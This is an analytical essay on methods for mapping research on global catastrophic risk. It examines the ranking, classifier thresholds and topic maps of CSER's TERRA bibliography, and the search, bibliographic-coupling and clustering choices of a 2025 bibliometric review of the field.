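Paper A ranks above paper B because more people have seen it, although everyone who read B thought it relevant. The team argues that more votes mean more information, which is fair when comparing A with D. The tie-break, which favours the paper with more votes, is harder to defend. When two papers have the same score, the one with more votes must also have more votes against it, so the more disputed paper always ranks higher. Paper C therefore ranks above paper D, even though nearly half of C's readers rejected it and none of D's did.

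The ranking also favours recent work. Since November 2017 the team has sent volunteers a monthly email asking them to assess new papers that the neural network rates as likely to be relevant. New papers therefore collect more votes than old ones, and only papers with many votes can reach the top of the ranking, or the very bottom if most of the votes go against them. Volunteers see the rest of the database in random order, so an important paper from 1985 may wait years for a second reader.

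CSER's online list, *All publications*, contains some odd results. A page fairly near the top includes John Leslie's "Testing the Doomsday Argument" and a study of recovery from global catastrophe, but also "The terrestrial impact cratering record", which looks like the kind of geological paper that the criteria exclude. Much lower in the list, a correction to a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence appears close to an astrophysics paper on clumps of gas, which has "Evidence for Global Collapse" in its title.

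Shackelford and colleagues advise treating the ranking only as a starting point, and suggest sorting the downloaded papers by average relevance or reading the titles in random order. Sorting by average relevance would remove the advantage of many votes, but it would rank a paper with a single favourable vote equal to one that ten people had all marked as relevant. They say that for a systematic review, the reviewer would presumably have to consider every paper that at least one person had marked as relevant.

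## How well TERRA's classifier and search terms work

At the end of August 2018, about a fifth of the papers in TERRA's database were still unread, and regular searches of Scopus kept adding more. The neural network is meant to pick out the unread papers most worth a person's time. It can choose only among papers that the search terms have found, so either the search or the network can miss a relevant paper.

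### How the network scores an abstract

Shackelford and colleagues built the network with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, using methods from a textbook by Aurélien Géron. They took the papers that volunteers had assessed, discarded those without abstracts, and split the rest at random into a training set (80%) and a test set (20%). They trained the network on the volunteers' labels in the training set, then compared its predictions for the test set with the volunteers' labels there.

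The network's input is the first 200 words of each abstract, which is about the average length, so many abstracts are cut short. It represents each word as a word embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how the word relates to others, so "pandemic" and "epidemic" can have similar numbers. A convolution layer applies the same calculation to one short run of neighbouring words after another. This helps with ambiguous phrases such as "survival of human", whose meaning depends on whether the next word is "civilisation" or "cells". Shackelford and colleagues describe the convolution layer as producing the embeddings, though in a typical network of this kind a separate layer does that first. A fully connected layer, in which every unit receives all the previous layer's results, then combines those results into an estimated probability that the paper is relevant.

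Someone still has to choose the probability at which a paper counts as relevant. For example, a paper with a probability of 0.3 would pass a threshold of 0.1 but not one of 0.5. The team set three thresholds, aiming to catch 50%, 75% and 95% of the relevant papers, and called the resulting models low-recall, medium-recall and high-recall.

The network can't score a paper that has no abstract, which probably rules out many editorials, book reviews and older articles. Volunteers can still come across these papers on the website.

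### What each threshold costs

On 28 August 2018 the team retrained the network and applied it to the 2,758 papers that nobody had yet assessed. The precision and recall below come from the test set. The team estimated the number of relevant papers found by multiplying the number selected by the precision.

| Model | Papers selected | Precision | Recall | Relevant papers found | Abstracts left unread |
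|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 1,258 | 24% | 96% | 305 | 1,500 (54%) |
| Medium recall | 696 | 33% | 75% | 233 | 2,062 (75%) |
| Low recall | 243 | 50% | 50% | 122 | 2,515 (91%) |

The high-recall model selects 46% of the papers, which cuts the reading by a little over half, and misses about 4% of the relevant ones. A random sample of the same size would, on average, contain 46% of the relevant papers. The low-recall model cuts the reading by nine tenths but misses half of the relevant papers.

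Finding each additional relevant paper takes much more reading as the lists get longer. The medium-recall list adds 453 abstracts to the low-recall list, of which about 111 (one in four) are relevant. The high-recall list adds another 562, of which 72 (one in eight) are relevant. If the recall estimate is right, only about 13 of the remaining 1,500 abstracts (one in 115) are relevant. Most readers could therefore reasonably stop at the high-recall threshold, though perhaps not for a systematic review that is supposed to miss nothing.

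These figures probably overstate the time saved. Shackelford and colleagues point out that people can dismiss many irrelevant papers quickly, and the network presumably rejects those same papers most easily. A reader can tell in a few seconds that a paper on tumour cells is irrelevant. Papers that take longer to judge, such as one on a severe but possibly not catastrophic drought, are more likely to remain on the list.

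### Three estimates of the same total

Dividing the number of relevant papers that each model found by its recall gives an estimate of how many relevant papers there were among the 2,758:

high recall: 305 ÷ 0.9589 ≈ 318

medium recall: 233 ÷ 0.7534 ≈ 309

low recall: 122 ÷ 0.5000 = 244

All three models screened the same papers, so their estimates of the total number of relevant papers should match. The first two nearly do, but the third, from the low-recall model, is about a quarter lower. If the true total is 318 and that model found 122 of them, its recall was 38%, not the 50% measured on the test set. Alternatively, its recall was 50% and its precision was higher than the test suggested. Either way, its test-set precision and recall do not both hold for the unread papers.

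The discrepancy arises because the network was less often confident about the unread papers. The published percentages imply that in the test set, the low-recall model selected 25 papers for every 100 the high-recall model selected. Among the unread papers, it selected only 19 for every 100. The smallest test set that fits the percentages has 146 relevant papers, which probably makes the gap too large to be chance. Volunteers were told to skip papers they were uncertain about, so the unread papers may have included a disproportionate number of borderline ones.

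The test may also slightly overstate how well the models work. A recall of exactly 50.00% suggests that the team chose its thresholds by looking at the test set. If so, recall on new papers could be somewhat lower.

Shackelford and colleagues made a separate estimate of how many of the 2,758 unread papers were relevant. At least two volunteers had marked as relevant 11% of the papers that had two or more assessors, and applying that rate to the unread papers gave 303. They noted that this was close to the 305 relevant papers that the high-recall model should have found. The better comparison is with 318, which includes the relevant papers that the model missed, but 303 is still close to that.

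The match depends on requiring two favourable votes, but a paper needs only one to enter the bibliography, and 23% of assessed papers had one. At that rate, about 640 of the unread papers would enter the bibliography, twice the estimate from the network's figures.

The team doesn't explain how it labelled papers on which volunteers disagreed when it trained the network. It is very unlikely to have counted every paper with one favourable vote as relevant. If 23% of papers were relevant, a model with 96% recall and 24% precision would have to select about 92% of all papers, but the high-recall model selected 46% of the unread ones. The network was therefore probably trained on a narrower definition of the subject than the bibliography uses. That may be an advantage, given how many doubtful papers are included on the strength of one vote, but it means the 96% recall figure doesn't measure the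 share of future bibliography entries that the model would catch.

The team judged the network good enough to recommend new papers by email, and possibly to replace people in a review where missing a few papers was acceptable. They thought it most useful when speed mattered more than completeness. They expected the network to matter less in the long run unless a better algorithm or training set raised both precision and recall, because volunteers sharing the work over many years could read everything.

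### A map of the search results

In April 2020 Haselwimmer examined the search another way, by drawing maps that place papers with similar abstracts close together. The method first counts how often each word or phrase occurs in each abstract. This is called a bag of words because it ignores where in the text they occur. Each word or phrase then becomes an axis, so an abstract that contains "nuclear winter" three times and "famine" once lies at 3 on one axis, 1 on another, and 0 on nearly all the rest.

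An algorithm called UMAP reduces the space from thousands of dimensions to two so that people can see it, keeping neighbouring papers together as far as possible. Another algorithm, HDBSCAN, then finds areas where papers are densely packed and gives each cluster a colour.

To label the clusters, Haselwimmer placed Wikipedia articles on the map as if they were papers. An article on climate change uses much the same vocabulary as research on the subject, so it should end up near that research. Only a few of TERRA's 29 search terms had a matching Wikipedia page, so Haselwimmer took most of the other labels from the list of related topics at the foot of the article "Global catastrophic risk", leaving out religion, myth and fiction. Three large clusters still had no label, and they turned out to be about risk, insurance and disasters in general.

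The report includes separate maps of all the search results and of the papers that volunteers had tagged as relevant. These looked so different that Haselwimmer could learn little from comparing them and made combined maps, with the tagged papers in blue and the others in orange. A large orange area near the top right was the cluster of 1,050 papers on cell biology and cancer, which Haselwimmer traced to the search term "survival of human". Its few blue dots disappeared on a map that showed only papers with two favourable votes.

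### Filtering out the cancer papers

Deleting "survival of human" from the search terms would remove these papers, but could also remove papers on the survival of human civilisation or human beings. Haselwimmer instead tried a filter that excludes a paper only if it contains "survival of human" and at least one of "cells", "cancer", "apoptosis" (a form of cell death) or "in vitro".

The filter caught 494 papers, none of which had two favourable votes. Some lay outside the problem area, so the filter removed fewer than half of the 1,050 papers there. On a new map without the filtered papers, the conspicuous cluster seemed to be gone, and smaller problem clusters had appeared elsewhere. Hundreds of the biomedical papers must still have been in the data, but they no longer stood out, perhaps because UMAP had laid out all the papers again.

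Haselwimmer thought the filter would be straightforward to add to TERRA but expected less from further filters of this kind. The filter would mainly help the volunteers, who would have fewer obviously irrelevant abstracts to read. It might do little for the monthly recommendations, because a network trained on thousands of labelled abstracts should already reject most papers about cancer cells. CSER's methods page still lists "survival of human" among the search terms and doesn't mention such a filter.

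In other parts of the map, relevant and irrelevant papers are hard to separate. They are mixed together around the label "Impact event", for example, probably because research on future asteroid strikes shares much of its vocabulary with research on ancient craters. Haselwimmer proposed assigning such papers to experienced reviewers and the easy ones to beginners.

### False clusters

Haselwimmer repeatedly warned against taking the maps at face value. Dimension-reduction algorithms can push points together to make a picture clearer, so a tight group on the map may contain papers with little in common. Adding the Wikipedia articles moved every paper on the map, although the clusters stayed broadly similar.

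Clusters can be misleading. Very few of the papers around the label "Pandemic" were about infectious disease, and most seemed to be about disasters in cities. Papers about the collapse of buildings and other structures appeared near "Societal collapse". Short abstracts may contain too few words for the method to place them well, and counting phrases doesn't distinguish between senses of "collapse". Word embeddings might have helped, but Haselwimmer left them out to keep the method simple and save computing time.

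The maps are therefore most useful for finding groups of papers to check by reading, as with the cancer papers. They are poor evidence of how the field divides into subjects, and they can't reveal relevant papers that the search missed, because they include only papers the search found. Haselwimmer suggested using the vocabulary of each genuine cluster to build a separate search for that subject, which might find some of the missing papers.

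### TERRA since 2018

CSER's public archive of the monthly updates, *TERRA updates 2019-2021*, lists 17 updates between July 2019 and January 2021. They contain 128 papers in total, with between 2 and 21 in each. CSER posted the archive in May 2023, but its home page for the project, *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*, describes the updates as running from June 2019 "to today". Volunteers may have kept receiving emails that CSER did not publish.

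The published updates include some marginal papers, even though they contain only a selection of the network's suggestions. CSER's June 2020 update listed eleven papers. David Manheim's "The Fragile World Hypothesis", on whether complexity makes civilisation prone to collapse, clearly belongs, as does a paper by Kaczmarek and Beard on whether causing human extinction would wrong our ancestors. But a bibliometric study of natural hazards, in which "earthquakes" and "landslides" are among the most frequent keywords, seems to fall outside TERRA's criteria.

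The website lists papers from 2024, so the search was still running that year. An introduction to the 2024 reprint of the paper by Shackelford and colleagues also describes TERRA as still maintained and updated. The latest retraining the team has reported was in August 2018. If that was the last, the network was trained on abstracts written before COVID-19 and the recent surge of writing about artificial intelligence, and the 2018 test results may be a poor guide to its performance on current papers.

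The bibliography has grown only modestly since August 2018, when CSER's list of papers that people had marked as relevant contained 2,313. It now runs to at least 279 pages of ten, or about 2,790 papers. The 2,634 papers that volunteers had not yet read in 2018 could account for the whole increase. If volunteers had marked between 15% and 23% of those as relevant, in line with their earlier votes, the list would have grown by 400 to 600. The centre has also removed some mistakes by hand, so the increase does not show exactly how many papers volunteers have added, but it suggests that few of them were published since 2018.

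Page 279 is far down the ranking, where papers of doubtful relevance are common. It includes "Scrolling for data or doom during COVID-19?", which contains the search term "doom", and an article comparing COVID-19 with the "diabetes pandemic". It also includes a 2024 article called "Preventing Nuclear War", which may rank low only because few people have assessed it.

The website separately lists papers that the network has selected but nobody has assessed. CSER's list for the strictest model includes a 2023 study of Antarctic sea ice after a nuclear war, whose lead author is the climate scientist Alan Robock, and a comparison of green policies at small firms in Slovakia and Hungary. A person could tell in seconds that only the first is relevant. The network correctly selected the sea-ice paper, but it can't enter the bibliography until somebody assesses it. For papers like this, the shortage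 of volunteers matters more than the quality of the classifier.

Research for Chapter 23 of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, the book that contains the reprint, drew on TERRA, according to the book's editors. In their 2025 review, Jehn and colleagues used TERRA's hand-tagged papers to check that the growth trend they found was not just a product of false hits. They took their main data from OpenAlex, although their team included Luke Kemp and Lalitha Sundaram, who had both worked on TERRA.

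Kemp also contributed to *No Place to Hide* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a later review of which parts of the world are most resilient to global catastrophes. The team searched OpenAlex for terms such as "nuclear winter", "extreme space weather" and "engineered pathogen" rather than starting from TERRA. TERRA's search terms leave out specific hazards, so its bibliography would have been an incomplete starting point.

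### What language models could change

A language model can apply written criteria to an abstract without first learning from thousands of labelled examples. This might improve both precision and recall, as TERRA's team wanted. CSER acknowledges some evidence for this in its guide to TERRA, but it wants to assess the technology responsibly and thinks it may be too soon to use it for screening.

Suppose a language model recognised 95% of the relevant papers and rejected 95% of the irrelevant ones. If 303 of TERRA's 2,758 unread papers were relevant, the model would find 288 of them and wrongly select about 123 others. A person would then have 411 abstracts to check, at a precision of 70%, instead of the 1,258 that the high-recall network selected. The trade-off between precision and recall would remain, but it would be much less severe.

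*No Place to Hide* shows how cautiously some researchers in the field still use language models. One person screened the titles and abstracts of all 3,200 search results, and two colleagues spot-checked the exclusions. Three reviewers then skimmed the remaining 551 papers in full and kept 147. Only after this did Jehn and colleagues use a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to sort the 147 papers by hazard and region so that they could divide up the reading. They did not use it to decide which papers were eligible. The review therefore provides no evidence on how well a language model would have screened the abstracts, but it does show how much work a model might save, since only 75 of the 3,200 papers remained after a full reading.

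Older forms of machine learning already save much reading. *The AI risk repository*, a review of published frameworks for classifying AI risks, began with 17,288 records. Its team used ASReview, a program that predicts, as people label records, which of the rest are most likely to be relevant. They read 7,945 records and stopped when the program's predictions suggested that further reading was unlikely to find much. This left 9,343 records (54%) unread, the same share that TERRA's high-recall model would have spared its readers.

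Better screening would recover only some of the missing papers, because many never appear in the search results. The final set for *No Place to Hide* had 152 documents. The database search supplied 75, and experts added the other 77 from their own knowledge, partly because much relevant research, such as work on volcanoes, isn't framed as being about global catastrophe. Similarly, 21 of the 43 documents in *The AI risk repository* came from the search, 13 from following citations and 9 from experts' suggestions.

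In both reviews, about half the documents came from outside the database search. TERRA's search may find a different share of the relevant literature, since the subjects and search terms differ and experts don't add papers systematically. But if a search found only half of the relevant literature, the recall of the whole procedure could not exceed 50%, even with a perfect classifier.

Language models could make a larger difference by allowing a broader search. If a model can screen a hundred thousand abstracts cheaply, the search can use terms such as "nuclear winter", "pandemic" and "asteroid", which bring in many irrelevant results but also find work on single hazards that TERRA leaves out. People would still need to decide what counts as a global catastrophe and check a sample of the model's decisions, including its rejections. TERRA's volunteers often disagreed about relevance, so their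 labels would be an uncertain standard for testing a model, and some of its apparent errors might be the volunteers' mistakes.

### The proposed "Doomsday Database"

Shackelford and colleagues hoped the bibliography would lead to a more ambitious "Doomsday Database" of all available evidence on the probability and impact of each class of risk. Governments and researchers could use it to compare risks and decide which to tackle first. They could also look for risks that could be managed together because they threaten the same critical system, such as the food supply, or spread in similar ways, as biological and digital replicators do.

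The team wanted a database like Conservation Evidence, which collects studies from across conservation on how well different actions work. They admitted that they found it hard to see how a crowdsourced bibliography could become such a database. They suggested building separate databases for narrower topics, such as artificial intelligence, if covering every risk proved impossible.

Compiling a bibliography requires deciding whether each paper is relevant, while compiling a database of probabilities requires extracting each figure, the outcome it refers to, the period it covers and the assumptions behind it. One paper might use past impacts to estimate the yearly chance that an asteroid kills a tenth of humanity, while another surveys experts on the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Both figures would fit in the same column, despite describing different outcomes over different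 periods and resting on very different kinds of evidence. Conservationists can try an action in many places and record what happens, but nobody can observe repeated human extinctions. Much of the literature is also philosophical argument, with no probabilities to extract.

Jehn and colleagues' experience with *No Place to Hide* suggests that even a modest version would be hard. They planned to record the same details for every document, including the hazard, the region, the type of resilience and whether the findings were quantitative. The documents varied so much in method and scope that this became unwieldy, so they wrote a narrative synthesis instead. They had only 147 eligible papers at that stage, about a twentieth of the number in TERRA's bibliography.

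## How the 2025 bibliometric review was done

For their 2025 review, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex for two phrases, used software to group the results by shared references, and then decided which groups belonged to the field. Judging two dozen groups is much quicker than judging 3,437 documents one at a time, the way people judge abstracts for TERRA. But the method keeps or discards whole groups, and whether a document is included depends on its reference list as well as its subject.

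### From 3,437 documents to 1,105

On 3 July 2024 the team downloaded every OpenAlex record that contained "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". The search covered titles and abstracts, plus the full text where OpenAlex had it. They chose OpenAlex because it is completely open and, in their view, similar in scope to the commercial catalogues.

Jehn and colleagues then discarded roughly half of the results because those documents shared no references with the main group. They also removed clusters of five or fewer documents, and documents with a total link strength below two, arguing that these have no direct relation to the subject and "only clutter the data". Finally, they removed whole clusters that they judged to be about something else.

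| Stage | Documents |
|---|---|
| Search results | 3,437 |
| Removed for sharing no references with the main group | Roughly 1,700 |
| Removed for weak links, in very small clusters or in clusters on other subjects | Roughly 600, by subtraction |
| Left in the ten final clusters | 1,105 |

The paper's abstract gives the first figure, which readers could easily mistake for the size of the field. The ten clusters contain only 1,105 documents, about a third as many. That is not a count of relevant papers either, because some of these documents mention existential risk only in passing or use the phrase in another sense, and some relevant papers were removed.

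Jehn and colleagues used a narrow search. By August 2018, TERRA's 29 search terms had found 12,635 papers in Scopus, nearly four times as many as their search found, although most were irrelevant. "Global catastrophe" had been the most productive search term for the Global Challenges Bibliography. Jehn and colleagues mention it as an alternative name for the subject but did not search for it.

The 2025 review justifies its narrow search by its purpose, which was to track work explicitly presented as part of existential-risk research and see which subjects researchers in the field study and which they neglect. Searching for two phrases is a reasonable way to do that.

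### How shared references become links

The review measures bibliographic coupling by fractional counting. In *Constructing bibliometric networks*, Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck (2016) argued for this over the more common full counting, which adds one to a link for every shared reference. They imagined a paper that cites a little-known article on its own topic and a famous review of a much wider area. The little-known article is the better guide to what the paper is about, but under full counting the famous review has far more influence on the paper's links because many more papers cite it.

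They also showed that a few papers can badly distort the results of full counting. In a network of 750 universities linked by co-authorship, papers with more than 20 participating universities made up 0.05% of the publications but produced 62% of the links. Universities grouped clearly by country on the map drawn with fractional counting, but not on the one drawn with full counting.

For documents, their formula for bibliographic coupling is:

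link between two documents = the sum, over every reference they share, of 1 ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the number of documents in the dataset that cite the reference. Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues state the formula for researchers, who may cite the same work several times. The case here is simpler because a document either cites a work or doesn't.

Suppose a dataset has four papers, all of which cite a popular introduction to existential risk. Papers A and B also cite a study of grain stores, and papers A and C also cite a model of soot in the atmosphere. They have no other references. Four papers cite the introduction, so it adds 1/3 to the link between every pair. Only two papers cite the grain study, so it adds 1 to the link between A and B, bringing the total to 1.33. The soot model does the same for A and C. The table compares this method with full counting and with dividing by n, the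 number of papers that cite a reference, instead of n − 1.

| | Full counting | Dividing by n − 1 | Dividing by n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link A–B | 2 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Link A–C | 2 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Each of the other four links | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Total link strength of A (3 references) | 5 | 3 | 1.75 |
| Total link strength of B and of C (2 references each) | 4 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Total link strength of D (1 reference) | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

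The popular introduction accounts for three fifths of A's total link strength with full counting, but one third with fractional counting, the same as each of A's other references.

Jehn and colleagues describe the calculation slightly differently. They write that they divided by the number of times the dataset's documents cite the reference, which would be n. But they also write that a document's total link strength can be as large as its number of references, which is possible only if the divisor is n − 1. A shared reference links a paper to n − 1 others, so dividing by n − 1 makes each shared reference add exactly 1 to the paper's total. Dividing by n would make each add less than 1, so the total would always be less than the number of references.

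The threshold of two also suggests that the divisor should be n − 1. According to the review, a document below this threshold shares only one reference with all the others. In the example, dividing by n − 1 puts only paper D below the threshold, while dividing by n would eliminate all four papers, including A, which shares three references. The team used VOSviewer, a widely used program for mapping literatures that offers the method of Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues, so the error is probably only in the wording and should not affect the results.

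With the correct divisor, a document's total link strength is the number of its references that at least one other document in the dataset also cites. Those references can be about anything, so a medical paper that uses "existential risk" for the danger to a patient can pass the threshold by sharing two references with other medical papers. A short comment on Bostrom that cites only Bostrom can't pass it.

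Jehn and colleagues say they used fractional counting to give all documents equal weight, which is also slightly off, because the method gives equal weight to references. A document with 100 shared references still has fifty times the total link strength of one with two. Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues mention another method, by Batagelj and Cerinšek, that adjusts for the length of the citing paper's reference list and would come closer to the stated aim. Leydesdorff and Park (2016) also point out in *Full and Fractional Counting in Bibliometric Networks* that this is one of several ways to count fractions. It is hard to know whether another method would have changed the clusters much.

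### Sorting the documents into clusters

VOSviewer groups documents by a technique based on modularity, which compares the actual links with those that chance would produce. Suppose one document has a total link strength of 10 and another has 20, and the totals of all documents add up to 1,000. If links formed at random in proportion to these totals, the expected link between the two would be:

10 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2

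An actual link of 1 is five times as strong as expected, which is a reason to put the two documents in the same cluster, while a link of 0.05 is a reason to keep them apart. These reasons often conflict, because document A may be strongly linked to B, and B to C, when A and C have nothing in common. The program searches for the grouping that maximizes the total amount by which links within clusters exceed their expected strength. It does not use titles or abstracts, so people have to work out afterwards what each cluster is about.

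The number of clusters depends partly on a setting called the resolution. A higher value produces more and smaller clusters. Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues chose 1.25 for their maps of universities. Jehn and colleagues kept the program's default values and do not report results for other values. The same links might have produced seven broad subjects or fifteen narrow ones, so the exact number of clusters, ten, has little significance.

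Each document also goes into only one cluster, even if it covers several subjects. This is how *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's general book on existential risk, ended up in a cluster about food security.

Jehn and colleagues defend VOSviewer as an established tool that tends to give better results than comparable methods. The two papers they cite for this come from the program's developers and their colleagues, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

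### Deciding which clusters to keep

The nine authors began with what they call a shallow scan. Each received the lists of documents, looked through titles and abstracts, and wrote a short description of every cluster without consulting the others. The group then agreed on a title for each cluster and dropped any that a majority did not consider relevant to global catastrophic or existential risk.

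In the second step, the deep scan, each author took one to three clusters and read the documents with the most citations, the strongest links to the rest of the dataset, or the closest match to the search terms. They decided whether each document was mainly about catastrophic risk or only mentioned it, and summarized each cluster. The team dropped three more clusters at this stage because they contained very few relevant documents, but described those few elsewhere in the review.

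The shallow scan removed clusters 6, 7, 8, 14, 15, 16, 22 and 23, and the deep scan removed 13, 20 and 21. If the numbering stopped at 23, twelve clusters should have remained, but the review describes ten, and its methods section does not explain the difference. The authors may have merged some clusters when they chose the titles, or removed two for another reason. If VOSviewer numbered the clusters from largest to smallest, as it normally does, three of the eight largest clusters in the search results were about something other than catastrophic risk.

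Removing whole clusters works well when irrelevant papers cite the same sources. Medical papers about risks to patients, for example, will tend to form their own cluster, which one vote can remove. But the method keeps irrelevant papers that share references with relevant ones, and it discards relevant papers that fall into a removed cluster. TERRA's volunteers could judge such papers individually.

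One of the two anonymous referees of the paper by Jehn and colleagues noted that much of the analysis depends on subjective judgement, so other researchers would be unlikely to get exactly the same results. The referee still considered the methods solid and as explicit as they could be. The editor asked only for minor revisions before accepting the paper.

The team published its data and code, so anyone can repeat the calculations, but another nine people might keep different clusters. For example, the team kept the cluster on transhumanism because many of its documents discuss human extinction or artificial intelligence, while conceding that transhumanism does not directly concern the understanding or management of catastrophic risk. A different group could reasonably have removed that cluster, which would have slightly changed every count in the review.

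The paper doesn't report how the votes divided, so readers can't tell which of the ten clusters were close calls. The split would have been useful to know because TERRA's volunteers often disagreed about individual papers. Clusters are probably easier to judge, since one doubtful paper matters less among fifty.

### "Existential risk" as a search term

Most of the false hits came from the term "existential risk", which Jehn and colleagues found was used even for threats to a single industry. In a 2022 paper on climate change, Huggel and colleagues use it for threats to the survival and basic needs of an individual, a community, a nation or humanity as a whole.

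The team kept the phrase "existential risk" anyway and relied on the later steps to remove the false hits. Dropping it would have been worse, since most documents in the artificial intelligence cluster use it. But the later steps removed only some of the false hits. Most studies in the pandemic cluster use the phrase to describe in general terms how dangerous pandemics are, and the team admits that the transhumanism cluster contains papers about risks to a single person. Such papers remain among the 1,105 and add to the counts for their subjects.

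The 2025 review recommends using "global catastrophic risk" as the name of the field and treating existential risk as its most extreme case. A search for the field's work would then return far fewer irrelevant papers. This is sensible advice for choosing keywords, although it doesn't make existing papers easier to find. It would be a pity if people stopped distinguishing the two ideas as a result, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity and one that kills everybody may call for different responses. An author who cares about the difference can put both phrases in the abstract.

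Their other suggestion on terminology could work against the first. They encourage more specialised terms, such as "global catastrophic biological risk" and "global catastrophic food failure", which was recently coined for a worldwide food shortfall of 5% or more over a period of years. Small communities could gather around such terms, and policymakers might find them easier to grasp. However, neither contains the exact phrase "global catastrophic risk", so the review's own search would miss a paper that used only one of these terms.

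### Documents that the method misses

OpenAlex does not have the full text of every document, so the search favours papers whose text is openly available. When OpenAlex has the full text, a single mention of "existential risk" anywhere in it is enough for a match, but otherwise a paper that discusses the subject throughout can be missed because the phrase is not in its title or abstract. Jehn and colleagues suspect that this happened to several papers by Torres and by Kallenborn and Ackerman on who might be willing and able to cause a global catastrophe.

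Gaps in OpenAlex's reference lists caused a larger loss, though the authors say most documents in the unconnected half lacked links because they have little in common with the field's literature. To avoid overlooking important research, they checked the unconnected documents by hand and described the relevant ones in a separate part of the review.

Their findings there suggest that missing data matters a good deal for the relevant documents. Many were books, including *The Era of Global Risk*, an introduction to the field edited by Beard and others. Many others were critiques. Cremer and Kemp, for instance, argue that the field relies too much on technological fixes and should become more diverse and democratic, and Schuster and Woods object to its openness to authoritarian solutions. A long critique of a field is hard to write without citing it, so OpenAlex most likely lacked these works'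 references. The unconnected documents also included Joseph Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk and one of Jehn's own papers, on how global catastrophes would affect the food trade.

The review includes these works because of the hand search, but its statistics leave them out. The team drew its charts from the clustered documents, so the unconnected books and critiques do not count towards any cluster's size or any author's output. The statistics therefore overstate how much of the field consists of journal articles, and probably how much its researchers agree.

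The procedure cannot find relevant work that never uses either phrase. Jehn cites his own study of how seaweed could feed people after a nuclear war. The search missed it because the study mentions neither global catastrophic nor existential risk. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, is also absent from the dataset, although it explicitly discusses the possibility of human extinction.

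Jehn and colleagues suggest that the search missed some of this work because researchers have little reason to mention global catastrophe in a paper about technical details, such as a study of one way to control a pandemic, even if worries about catastrophe motivated the research. This probably explains why the search found so many general and conceptual documents. The field's practical work may be considerably larger, compared with its philosophy, than the dataset suggests. Later researchers could use the review's list of the main keywords in each cluster for a broader search.

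The download date also limits the review, which appeared in July 2025 but includes data only up to early July 2024.

### The authors and their funder

Jehn and eight colleagues work in the field they measured. Two of the nine list an affiliation with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, and three more list Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Seth Baum and ALLFED's David Denkenberger, who have the most documents in the dataset, commented on drafts. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds research on catastrophic risks, paid for the study. The corresponding author declared that none of the nine had competing interests.

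The 2025 review presents its team's experience as a strength, since everyone who scanned the clusters had worked or published on the subject. An outsider would struggle to tell a serious discussion of existential risk from a passing reference. But insiders are likely to see their own kind of research as central, and here they decided which clusters counted. Including one or two outside readers in the shallow scan would have been a useful check.

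The authors also have a stake in some of the conclusions. The review recommends more research on hazards other than AI, which would benefit ALLFED, the lead author's employer. When Jehn and colleagues posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a comment, apparently by Jehn, said that the paper felt "a bit like a requiem to the field" because so much of the money now went to AI. The comment also mentioned that ALLFED was having to cut a large part of its programmes, and urged Open Philanthropy and other funders to support more work on other risks. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, which criticises how such funders spend their money, so the recommendation does not appear intended to please the sponsor. It may well be right, but the possible benefit to ALLFED is a reason to examine the counts behind it carefully.

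## Growth, subject clusters and journals in the 2025 review

The number of documents in the ten clusters rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, the last full year before Jehn and colleagues downloaded their data. They conclude that the field is growing rapidly and is now firmly established. Because the counts still include some papers that mention catastrophic risk only in passing, the trend is more reliable than the figure for any one year.

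A rise from 10 to 150 in thirteen years averages about 23% a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a third years. The rate depends heavily on the small starting figure. If the true count for 2010 were 15, the average would be about 19%.

The number of documents published each year seems to have grown faster than 23% a year at first and more slowly later. Constant growth of 23% a year would have produced about 750 documents from 2010 to 2023. The ten clusters contain 1,105, of which probably no more than 200 date from before 2010 or from the first half of 2024, leaving about 900. If the annual count had risen by the same number of papers each year, the total would have been 1,120, so actual growth probably fell between a constant rate and a straight line.

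Conceptual and governance work dominated the decade to 2010. Since then, documents have been spread more evenly across the clusters, as governance's share has fallen steadily and research on food security began in 2015. Jehn and colleagues compare this to research on degrowth, another young field that began narrowly and then branched out. But before 2010 there were ten or fewer documents a year, so two or three papers could change a cluster's share considerably.

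### The dip in 2020

The count dropped in 2020, although the world's total output of scientific papers did not. Jehn and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 may explain the drop. The pandemic cluster grew that year while every other cluster shrank or stayed the same size, and they take this as a sign that researchers dropped other subjects to work on the pandemic. Some would have written academic papers about it, which added to the pandemic cluster, while others would have worked on it outside academia, which lowered the total. They cite a similar pattern in the life sciences, where Riccaboni and Verginer found that the number of papers on COVID-19 rose rapidly in 2020 while the number on all other topics fell.

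Researchers switching to pandemic work could well explain the fall in other subjects, but it is a less convincing explanation for the rise in pandemic papers. Most papers in the pandemic cluster use "existential risk" only loosely, so health researchers who had never worked on global catastrophes could have written them without anyone switching subjects. The timing also fits slightly badly, because many papers published in 2020 must have been written in 2019, so part of the drop in other subjects should have appeared in 2021. One test would be to check whether the researchers who wrote the 2020 pandemic papers had previously published in other clusters.

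### Why TERRA's trend looks different

Shackelford and colleagues described a rapid fall in publications after 2010, when the 2025 review's count rises sharply. Yet Jehn and colleagues write, without giving figures, that TERRA's hand-tagged papers mirror their own trend. The two statements are hard to reconcile for the years just after 2010. Jehn and colleagues may mean the rise over several decades, which both datasets show.

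TERRA's bibliography is very unlikely to match the most recent growth. It has gained only about 480 entries since August 2018, regardless of publication date. At 100 to 150 papers a year, the period from 2019 to 2023 alone would have added 500 to 750.

Different search terms seem the most likely reason for the disagreement. TERRA's published trend line shows roughly 100 relevant papers in 2010, about ten times the 2025 review's figure. Even if half of TERRA's papers were mistakes by a single volunteer, most of the rest must either have lacked the phrases "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" or have been removed when Jehn and colleagues filtered their results. The rise from 10 to 150 therefore partly reflects wider use of those two phrases. Research that instead used terms such as "doomsday" or "human survival" could have declined over the same years without affecting the count.

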